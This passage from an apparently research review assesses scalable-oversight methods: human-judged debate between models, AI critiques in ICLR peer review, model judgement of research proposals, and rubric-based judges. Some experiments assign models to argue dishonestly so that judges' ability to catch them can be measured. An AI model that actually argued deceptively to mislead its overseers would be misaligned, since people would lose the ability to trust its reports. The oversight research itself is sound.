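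One possible reason was that the two sides had not replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments and gave selected judges five minutes per judgement. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. This difference could easily be chance.

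A year later, Michael and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate over consultancy. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team.

The most important change was probably that judges could no longer read the story. In the 2022 experiments, an argument could help only if it contained something judges couldn't find by skimming. In 2023, judges started at about 50% accuracy and knew only what the debaters told them or quoted, and a program marked genuine quotations. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average. Almost any honest information would help a judge in that position, and no group saw only the quotations, so the rise from 50% to 84% doesn't measure what the arguments contributed.

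The debates also differed in that judges could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, with a small penalty to their score. Debaters always had to expect another reply, which may have discouraged weak claims. Michael and colleagues made these changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

The ten-point lead over consultancy is better evidence that an opponent helps. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to supply that evidence. This only works if the opponent is competent, and in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't used the evidence well.

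GPT-4 was not yet competent enough at debating. When it took over the arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. It often repeated quotations and responded poorly to the other side. The later results with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that the model or its instructions were at fault, rather than debate between models in general.

### Reading, mathematics and code

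Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the procedures on nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged. The judge could not see the article in the reading tasks, but in the others it saw everything the debaters saw.

| Task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
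|---|---|---|
| Reading, with the article hidden | More accurate | More accurate for all but the weakest judge |
| Mathematics and code, logic, science and general knowledge | More accurate | More accurate for one judge, no clear difference for one, less accurate for two |
| Questions with images (one judge) | More accurate | No clear difference |

The advantage over consultancy carried over from reading to the other subjects, but the advantage over working alone mostly didn't. Even in the reading tasks, judges did best when they read the article themselves. In the coding task, judges chose between short Python programs that solved school mathematics problems, so the result is weak evidence about reviewing real software.

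Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve concerned logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other twelve concerned common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had picked the interpretation that suited its side. Disputes over real arguments often involve such ambiguities, which a judge can't resolve by checking a fact.

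When a consultant model argued alone for the answer it believed, judges followed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of its wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of its right ones. Debate may therefore be more useful for protecting against a model's mistakes than for raising average accuracy.

A later test on harder code was more favourable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve competition programming problems or visual logic puzzles. A critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither model had to defend a position it had assessed as false, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five model pairs tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with input from the solver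 alone, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked its critiques. In the two critic-judge pairs where it didn't help, the judges did less checking of their own once they had a critique. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The rule is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but it fits the results for human code reviewers, who gained little from a critic that was no better than they were.

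### Whether the replies matter

Elasky and colleagues also removed every reply, leaving the judge with the solution and one independent critique. The verdicts did not measurably change. On checkable problems, ordinary critique assistance may therefore give nearly all the benefit of a debate with less text to produce and read, at least when the judge is a model.

On reading questions, most of the benefit of debate seems to come from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes double consultancy, where the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side responds to the other. On easier questions, accuracy was 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On harder ones, it was 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. The second case accounts for nearly all of the gain on easier questions but about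 three fifths of it on harder ones, so replies may matter more as questions get harder.

Competition may not be the best way to use two models either. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that judges did better in 10 of 12 comparisons when models worked together to resolve their disagreements. The weakest judges gained most from cooperation, while debate worked better for stronger ones. If people follow the same pattern, raters who know little about a subject may be better off with a joint account of where two critics differ than with a debate between them.

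### Whether the gains depend on quotable evidence

The largest gains came from experiments where debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't read. Quotations also helped in the first 2022 experiment, where arguments added nothing. Kenton and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues (2024), whose judges did better with verified quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, where raters could search for evidence themselves, a one-round debate brought no significant improvement.

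Judges who read debates about unfamiliar science improved without any quotations, so quotations aren't necessary. But those debates contained specific facts, such as the year Concorde entered service, and the judges had known little about the subject. The gains seem to depend on a debate giving judges relevant information they lacked. Verified quotations are a particularly safe form of such information, although a debater can still quote selectively.

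A rater comparing two argumentative essays may gain less from a debate between critics, because the rater can already read both essays in full. To help, the critics would have to add outside facts or point out something the rater had overlooked. None of these experiments asked people to grade an essay; their judges chose between two answers, knowing that one was correct.

### Arguments about values

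These experiments also exclude disputes with no correct answer. Kenton and colleagues left out a set of business ethics questions because it lacked clearly right and wrong answers. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics for a similar reason. They could have measured whether a debate changed people's minds, but not whether it improved their judgements.

Michael and colleagues point out that when a question is ambiguous, the best answer can depend on the judge's situation, values and goals, which debaters would need to know or ask about. They also warn that a debater could persuade the judge to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

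Debate could still help with the factual parts of a dispute about values. For the essay on cars, one side might produce figures on whether shops in similar cities lost trade, and the other might show that those cities had better buses. A rater could check both, but would still have to judge how much weight to give drivers' convenience against cleaner air. If one position were easier to defend eloquently, debate could move raters towards it without giving them a better reason.

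## Research papers and proposals: critiques where experts disagree

Some criticisms of a research paper are as easy to check as a bug, such as "The table lists 40 patients and the text lists 44." Others, such as "This result isn't important enough," are impossible to settle when a conference has to decide. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten common reviewing criteria by how much reliable evidence exists at the time of that decision. Only completeness of reporting counts as relatively reliable. Reviewers have partial evidence about soundness, methods, coverage of earlier work, reproducibility and ethics. They have no reliable standard for novelty, importance, clarity or fit with the venue.

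Experts often disagree about which papers to accept. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers separately. They reached different decisions on about 25% of the papers, according to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted. The two figures are consistent if each committee accepted about 22% of papers, because most of their agreement then came from papers they both rejected. Committees that accepted 22% at random would have disagreed on about 34%, so the experts agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance.

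### The trial at ICLR 2025

Thakkar and colleagues tested model-written comments at another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2025, which received 11,603 submissions and assigned each to about four reviewers. Their system read a completed review alongside the paper and privately sent the reviewer comments criticising the review. The researchers designed it not to suggest new objections to the paper.

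The comments were requests to make vague criticisms specific or rephrase unprofessional remarks, and pointers to passages that might already answer reviewers' questions. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" After a comment from the system that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, the reviewer revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Five copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the comments. Two drafted them, one merged the drafts, one removed inaccurate or trivial comments, and one formatted the rest. Reviewers could ignore the comments, which only they and the conference's program chairs could see.

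The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected to receive comments. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The system sent comments on 18,946 of the reviews in the feedback group and rated most of the others good enough already.

| Measure | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer revised the review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those who received comments |
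| Average increase in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewer's answer to that reply | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewer changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewer changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Paper accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% figure excludes selected reviews that received no comments. At least 22.4% of all 22,467 selected reviews changed, so the comments led to revisions in at least 13 of every 100.

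Reviewers who revised their reviews after receiving comments added 80 words on average. The researchers used a model to compare the versions and estimated that reviewers had adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 comments, or nearly 18%. Some reviewers copied comments word for word. After one reviewer complained that a paper covered only image classification, the system suggested two questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review.

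Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews in which the reviewers adopted more than 60% of the comments, so the 89% doesn't describe revised reviews in general. The paper also cites evidence that people tend to rate longer reviews more highly, which could explain part of the preference.

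The comments had no significant effect on average scores or on acceptance. The 95% interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from roughly −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, which rules out a large overall shift. But reviewers could have become more accurate without changing the average score, by raising some papers' scores and lowering others'.

The trial gives good evidence that model comments can make reviews more specific, but it doesn't show whether reviewers found more real flaws in the papers, because nobody had a list of the flaws to find. The comments most relevant to accuracy were those about misunderstandings. The system rarely made them because the researchers required it to be certain and to quote the passage the reviewer had missed.

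### Four people and one critique

Wang and colleagues tried something closer to critique assistance on one paper. They chose an ICLR 2025 submission that had divided its four original reviewers, who gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper without a score. Four new people read the critique and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it.

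The spread of the scores (their standard deviation) fell from about 2.1 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that a long list of strengths and weaknesses may have drawn everyone towards a borderline score. Only two of the four had looked at the paper itself.

A shared critique can produce agreement whether or not it is right. Suppose each rater's own opinion has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a critique implies a score that is $b$ points off. If each of $n$ raters gives the critique a weight of $w$ and their own opinion a weight of $1-w$, the spread of their scores falls to $(1-w)\sigma$. The typical error of their average is

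$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-w)^2\sigma^2}{n} + w^2b^2}.$$

Without a critique, the average score of four raters with $\sigma = 2$ is typically off by 1 point. If each rater gives a critique 75% weight, $\sigma$ falls to 0.5, about what Wang and colleagues observed. The typical error of the average then falls to 0.45 if the critique is half a point off, but rises to 1.5 if it is two points off. The raters agree equally well in both cases, so their agreement can't show whether the critique helped.

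The fall in disagreement may not have come from the critique. Wang and colleagues picked the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, and four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a critique. The original reviewers had also read the authors' reply, and three of the four new reviewers worked on AI security, so they may have had similar standards. A fair comparison would use many papers and include similar reviewers who score them without a critique.

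The study also shows that the same critique can lead to different scores. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, but none of the four people who read that critique gave more than a 6. The experienced area chair the researchers recruited to make the final decision rejected the paper, as the conference had, but the rejection doesn't establish what score the paper deserved.

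All four people found the task easier than ordinary reviewing. Three thought it improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had consulted the paper, thought it lowered the quality and worried that the critique might be biased.

### Whether models can recognise a good proposal

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

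Discussion could have made each pair agree without making either person more accurate, so Baig and colleagues compared the scores with those of researchers outside the pair. Across all judgements, agreement with outsiders was 53% before discussion and 49% after, about what guessing would give. Among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before and 68% after. Each of these two figures comes from only about 70 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance.

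The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident and gave one proposal a score at least two points higher, out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. This figure applies to unusually clear cases, because most pairs in the original data didn't meet both conditions.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Guessing on 92 pairs would give a score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times in twenty, and the other 18 models all scored within that range on the main test. With so many models, the best guesser could well reach 60%. But Fable 5 also improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% to 60% when it compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them separately, which suggests some real ability. Baig and colleagues varied reasoning length for four other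 models, and none improved in both formats.

Some of the models' mistakes came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate new attacks. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on this. According to *TASTE*'s own online summary, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

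A commenter on that summary objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. One author accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. Another commenter pointed out that people had spent only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models couldn't search the web. More time or better tools might therefore widen or narrow the gap.

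Nobody in this experiment used a model's critique, so the results don't show whether critiques would help researchers choose. A model with poor overall judgement could still point out useful facts. Researchers sometimes disagreed because one of them had misread a proposal, and a critique that quoted the right passage could correct that. Other disagreements were about how well a technique would work, which is much harder to settle before anyone has tried it.

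Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such shortcuts might help a model predict that researcher's score without helping it recognise good research.

Models also differ from human reviewers on completed papers. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers, giving it an example paper for each possible score. Its scores were closer to the human reviewers' on papers they rated highly, but it scored weaker papers higher than they did. Its reviews focused more on experiments and technical implementation than people's did, and less on novelty and clear presentation. Zhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of ICLR in which AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than other reviews of the same papers. Reviewers who use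 models however they choose may therefore give higher scores under the models' influence, although the carefully restricted comments in the ICLR trial didn't noticeably raise scores.

### How experts rate model critiques

Model critiques look better when researchers rate their usefulness. Thakkar and colleagues cite a survey of 308 researchers who received GPT-4's comments on their papers. Of these, 57.4% found the comments helpful. 82.4% found them more useful than comments from at least some human reviewers, which is a modest standard because most researchers have received a poor review.

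GPT-4's comments in that work overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31% to 39%, about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped. A critic can therefore miss most of one expert's objections and still resemble an ordinary reviewer. Matching a reviewer is a weak test of a critic, because an objection that only one of them raises might be mistaken or might identify an important flaw that the other missed.

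*UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) found that models outperformed a human baseline at criticising a survey experiment. It compared critiques from three sources: Claude Opus 4.6 reading the survey, a system that first had 50 simulated participants answer it, and a pilot with six paid participants. Four of the paper's authors rated each critique from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (a flaw that could seriously compromise the results). The averages were 2.31 for the model alone, 2.44 for the system and 1.53 for the human participants.

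The result shows that models can criticise an experiment before anyone pays to run it. But the human critics were not experts, and only two of the six participants provided critical feedback. The raters had also helped develop the system. They often disagreed at first, and reached good agreement only after several rounds of discussing and revising their scoring rules.

Hazra and colleagues also had 12 experienced researchers use the system on their own studies. The researchers judged 440 critiques and used 58% of them in revisions. They lowered the critic's severity rating 199 times and raised it 51 times, so they often considered a valid point less serious than the critic's rating indicated. Of the 11 who reported how long the process took, five said it took longer than reviewing the study alone, and four said it took less time.

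A few cases provide firmer evidence than these opinions. One researcher's survey in Ethiopia asked people whether "that phone" had an active SIM card, even if they had just said they didn't own a phone. The researcher had already discovered the mistake in the field, and the critic found it without knowing this, so the fieldwork independently supported the critique. Systematically comparing critiques with problems that later emerge in real studies would be more informative than asking experts how useful the critiques seem.

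Google's ScholarPeer also did well, though the main judge was a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches earlier research, looks for missing comparisons and questions a paper's reasoning. The team tested it on about 1,800 ICLR submissions. Against reviews by the same underlying model with web search, ScholarPeer's reviews won 70% of overall comparisons and lost 29%. On technical accuracy, however, they won 37% and lost 36%. The extra steps seem to have made reviews more useful to authors but not much more accurate, at least in the judge's opinion.

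### Papers with known errors

To measure what share of missed errors a critic helps reviewers catch, an experimenter would need papers with known errors and reviewers who look for them with and without the critic. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on ordinary research papers. The closest evidence is about models working alone, such as the critic that found roughly 60% of the known errors in 100 mathematics papers, or the models that endorsed flawed proofs in economics.

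Models may be better at finding an error than at deciding which paper is better. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Sheng, 2025) cites work in which GPT-4 did well at identifying errors in papers but chose the wrong one of two abstracts in six of ten comparisons. Li and colleagues tested an older Gemini model on 246 articles from leading journals. Its summaries were acceptable, but its grades did not distinguish well between articles and its comments were seldom insightful. The articles were hard to tell apart because all had passed review at these journals, and current models might do better.

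A larger collection doesn't necessarily have more reliable labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from ICLR submissions and labels them with reviewers' soundness scores. This can test whether a model predicts those scores, but a low score may reflect a reviewer's misunderstanding, and a high one may mean every reviewer missed the same flaw.

Papers with published corrections would be better test cases. An experimenter could remove the correction, ask reviewers to find the error, and give half of them a critique. The papers would have to be newer than the critic's training data, or the critic might have been trained on the correction. The test should also include sound papers to reveal false alarms, although a paper without a correction may still contain errors. Planting errors would partly solve that problem, since the experimenter could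 compare each altered paper with the original.

### The case against relying on these methods for research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that critique, debate and similar methods may fail where they are most needed. They consider a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making more advanced AI safe. They worry about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is consistently flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on today's models reveals about a more powerful model.

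Many oversight methods break a hard question into smaller ones that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will need the same kind of judgement as the original. A critic might correctly report that an experiment used an artificial setting, but a rater would still have to decide how much that weakens the conclusion. Experts who disagree about the original question may disagree about that too.

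Their other main objection is about combining evidence. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and are all wrong when it is false, the chance is at least 20%. Even if critiques of the individual papers turn up no mistake in any calculation, readers could still be far too confident.

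Bowkis and colleagues expect these problems to be worse when AI does the research. Training models to win human approval leaves the mistakes people tend to miss. Agents built from the same model may also repeat one another's mistakes, and they can produce more work than people have time to check. In most fields later experiments expose such errors, but here developers might have deployed a dangerous system by then.

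Bowkis and colleagues provide part of the reply themselves when they accept that breaking up a question is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, even if none of them is easy. Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook errors, so a critic can improve on current practice without being perfect. In DeepFact, specialists judged claims in research reports far more accurately after AI agents challenged them with evidence, which suggests that such improvements are possible.

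That reply works best for errors that someone can eventually check, such as a misread source or a faulty analysis. DeepFact's specialists judged single claims, not whether a whole body of research justified deploying a powerful system. So Bowkis and colleagues are still right in their narrower claim that nobody has shown these methods to be reliable for such decisions. But their prediction that AI research will contain more undetected errors than human research is still largely untested.

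They propose experiments that could test both sides of the argument. Non-experts could use different oversight methods to judge research that experts can assess reliably, or to work on finished projects whose results the models haven't seen. Another team could have a model hide errors in a collection of papers, then count how many of the errors reviewers find with an agent's help. If some of those errors involved assumptions shared by several papers, the experiment would also test whether reviewers catch the kind of problem that single-paper critiques are most likely to miss.

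## Advice and creative writing: when raters want different things

Suppose someone with two children asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and go freelance. They have £12,000 in savings and spend £2,500 a month. The chatbot tells them to leave, because their savings will last six months, most successful freelancers once took the same risk, and people tend to regret the chances they didn't take. A critic might make these comments:

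| Comment | Kind | What a rater can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "£12,000 lasts less than five months at £2,500 a month." | Factual error | Do the division |
| "The answer doesn't ask whether a partner has an income." | Omission | Confirm that the question is missing, then decide whether it was needed |
| "Freelancers who failed took the same risk." | Poor reasoning | Follow the argument without looking anything up |
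| "The answer gives too little weight to the children's security." | Values | Agree or disagree |
| "The tone is too blunt." | Taste | Agree or disagree |

A rater can settle the first comment as easily as a bug report, but can only agree or disagree with the last two, which reflect differences in priorities rather than mistakes.

Many comments combine a factual claim with a value judgement. For example, "Freelance income is too unstable for a parent" depends on both how much freelancers' earnings vary and how much variation a parent should accept.

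### When no answer satisfies everyone

Saunders and colleagues list "reconcilable preferences" among the assumptions behind their method, because on subjective tasks every answer may be open to criticism. If one rater thinks advising someone to leave is always reckless and another thinks advising them to stay is always timid, one of them will object to either recommendation. An answer that sets out both sides may annoy a third rater who wanted a clear recommendation. The researchers therefore doubt that critiques make sense as a training signal for very subjective tasks.

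Saunders and colleagues also suggest, as a counterpoint, that a strong critic could list many possible flaws and each rater could rank the ones they care about without having to find them all. That would make it easier to adapt a model to individual raters. Critiques might also resolve some disagreements, because one rater may have missed a problem, such as a slur they didn't recognise. Saunders and colleagues didn't test either idea.

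Even if both work, an ordinary reward model would lose much of the benefit. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the advice to leave and 40 prefer the advice to stay. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores then differ by

$$r_{\text{leave}} - r_{\text{stay}} = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.41.$$

If 60 of 100 raters prefer advice to leave, a chatbot trained to raise its score will lean towards telling everyone to leave, including people who share the other 40 raters' priorities. Critiques might help every rater express their preferences more accurately without changing the 60-to-40 split. To use that information, a developer would have to record which rater wanted what, or train the chatbot to ask users about their priorities.

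### How far raters agree about writing

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two collections of preference judgements. In some, raters differed in personal taste or in how they wanted an answer laid out. Raters also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gathers agreement figures from earlier studies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among experts who judged stories was between 0.27 and 0.39 on qualities such as pacing, coherence and character. Annotators who checked factual claims reached 0.68 in one large study, but professional fact-checkers reached only 0.38 and 0.52 in two others.

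Agreement between raters can be even lower. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated each of 100 model-written pieces, and their agreement was 0.23 on craft and 0.04 on originality.

These raters still shared some standards. Each of the 50 pairs contained one piece a model wrote after getting its instructions all at once and one it wrote after getting them bit by bit. The average craft rating was higher for the all-at-once piece in 34 pairs and for the bit-by-bit piece in 10. Averages can reveal a common standard that is hard to see in one person's scores, so an experiment with critiques would need several raters per story.

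### What studies of people have measured

No published experiment appears to compare how people judge advice or fiction with and without model-written critiques, so any effect on their accuracy or agreement is unknown.

Several studies are related to this question, but none tests it. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated anonymous replies to people seeking help with their well-being. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 Americans rated financial advice in different styles. Neither study showed raters a critique. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) examines model-written feedback on fiction, but people rated the feedback, not the stories.

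The financial study kept the facts and the recommendation the same across styles, a design that would suit a test of critiques with planted mistakes. Where ratings depend on values, researchers could compare each rater's quick verdict with their own verdict after long reflection, so that each person supplies their own standard.

The closest evidence comes from essay marking. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) had ten student teachers and five experienced teachers mark 50 short English essays by Chinese school pupils. The graders first worked alone, then saw a model's marks, confidence and explanations and could change their own marks. The table shows agreement with the official marks, where 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large differences count more than small ones.

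| Grader | Alone | With the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Student teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Model | 0.73 | – |

The student teachers' gain was statistically significant, but they would have scored 0.73 by copying the model's marks. The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because everyone saw the marks too. Rereading the essays may also have helped.

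Experienced teachers scored higher with the model's help than the model did alone, which copying its answers can't explain. But their improvement over working alone wasn't significant. Xiao and colleagues conclude that help brought the student teachers up to the experts' level, since the remaining difference between 0.66 and 0.71 wasn't significant either. With so few graders, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups were equally good.

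These essays also came with official guidelines covering content, language and structure. Raters who mark advice about leaving a job have no such scheme.

When raters see a model's suggestions, their agreement is easy to misread because the suggestions may have influenced their choices. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, people labelled the themes in 200 quotes, mostly about COVID-19 and vaccine decisions. When people worked alone, only 8% of the labels GPT-4 had picked were chosen by all five annotators. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, the figure was 38%. When the suggestions were shown as text, the number of quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. A critic that kept mentioning financial security could similarly change what raters think career advice should be about.

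### Turning quality into a checklist

The main substitute for an overall impression is a rubric, a written checklist for one particular request. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, assembled 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a human preference between them. They produced the rubrics as follows:

1. Two people separately read the request, but not the answers, and write yes-or-no questions that each test one requirement. Some requirements are implicit. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks.
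2. A senior reviewer merges the two lists, keeps the items that both support, and removes subjective or ambiguous ones.
3. Reviewers check the list for contradictions and overlaps. Most final rubrics have four to six items.

A judge model then checks both answers against the list and picks the better one. Items in RubricBench have no weights. By contrast, as *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) notes, HealthBench assigns positive or negative points to each item. HealthBench is a test of medical conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. With such points, a common formula is

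$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for good features present} + \text{points for bad features absent}}{\text{total points, ignoring signs}}.$$

A rubric for the career question might look like this:

| Item | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out correctly how long the savings will last | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about other household income | +3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the notice period | +2 | Yes | No |
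| Tells the person what to decide | −3 | Yes | No |

Answer A scores 6 out of 12 (50%) and B scores 10 out of 12 (83%). But someone who wants a clear recommendation would give the last item +3, and A would then score 75% and B 58%. The rubric makes scoring consistent, but its author has settled the disagreement about values before anyone reads the answers.

### Model-written and human-written rubrics

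Zhang and colleagues tested the same judge models with no rubric, with a rubric the model wrote itself, and with the human-written rubric. The table shows how often three of the seven judges picked the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Model's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

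Some scores are below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers favoured pairs in which the worse answer looks better, for instance by being longer or neatly formatted.

The models often wrote rubrics that tested the wrong things. One user asked, without giving an interest rate, what 120,000 in savings would be worth after 30 years. A single deposit of that size would grow to about 291,000 at 3% a year and 519,000 at 5%. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

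Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items, and more than half of their own items matched no human item. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated, but reached 75% with two randomly chosen human items. A useful critique also depends on knowing which shortcomings matter.

A later method nearly closed the gap between model-written and human rubrics. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model examine about 36,600 pairs of answers with known human preferences and propose criteria that would separate the better answer from the worse. Their system then picks six criteria for each new request. One judge model scored 59.0% with its own rubrics, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with human rubrics. On safety questions, the learned criteria still trailed, scoring 83.8% against 92.5% for the human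 rubrics.

So models can learn what people look for, given enough examples of their choices. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but RubricBench may still favour criteria learned from similar raters.

### Using human critiques to train judges

A judge model can also pick the preferred answer for bad reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke people's written reasons for their preferences into separate points and counted how many a model also gave. Even the best models gave about 40% of them. In one comparison of advertisements, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that people preferred. o3 gave three of the four human reasons, including that the other answer broke the length limit, while o3-mini praised the emojis and gave none of the four.

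*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to train judges to give better reasons. Rewarding only the verdict can reward a bad critique, as with DeepSeek's proof critic, especially since a judge choosing between two answers is often right by luck. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers used 12,000 comparisons with critiques and 48,000 with only a preference.

They first train a helper model to turn a comparison into a list of points that a good critique should cover, using the human critiques as a guide. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If there are $m$, $u$ and $e$ of these respectively, the critique's quality is

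$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one scores $6/9$, or about 0.67. The judge earns this score as a bonus only if its verdict is also correct. The helpers then supply the same kind of feedback on comparisons that have no human critique.

The table shows results for judges based on Gemma 3 12B. LitBench and WQ-Arena test how well the judges assess writing, and the average covers all seven tests in the study.

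| Training | LitBench | WQ-Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 63.8 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| Preferences only (DPO) | 69.3 | 61.8 | 66.9 |
| Preferences only (GRPO) | 66.7 | 61.9 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH | 69.6 | 65.2 | 70.3 |

Human critiques therefore improved judgements of writing, but unevenly. On WQ-Arena, EnGRICH gained more than three points over training on preferences alone, while on LitBench it beat the better of those two methods by only 0.3. Imitating the critiques directly made the judge worse on LitBench.

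The critiques improved too. When the judge picked the right answer, GPT-5.5 rated 17% of the judge's critiques unreliable, compared with 26% when Li and colleagues removed the bonus. But "unreliable" means that a critique's main argument differed too much from a human's, and two people can prefer the same story for different good reasons. EnGRICH also trains a model to judge by itself, and nobody tested whether its critiques help human raters.

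The tests may also understate the problem of differing tastes. For their own creative-writing test, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 examples and kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. A judge's score on such a test shows how well it handles the clearer cases, but not what it should do when readers want different things.

### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist works best for requirements that someone can name in advance and check separately, such as keeping a story under 500 words or mentioning the notice period in career advice. It is much worse at capturing how well the parts work together. A story can have distinct characters, a vivid setting and a surprising ending, and still be dull. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no items may miss such differences of degree in creative writing.

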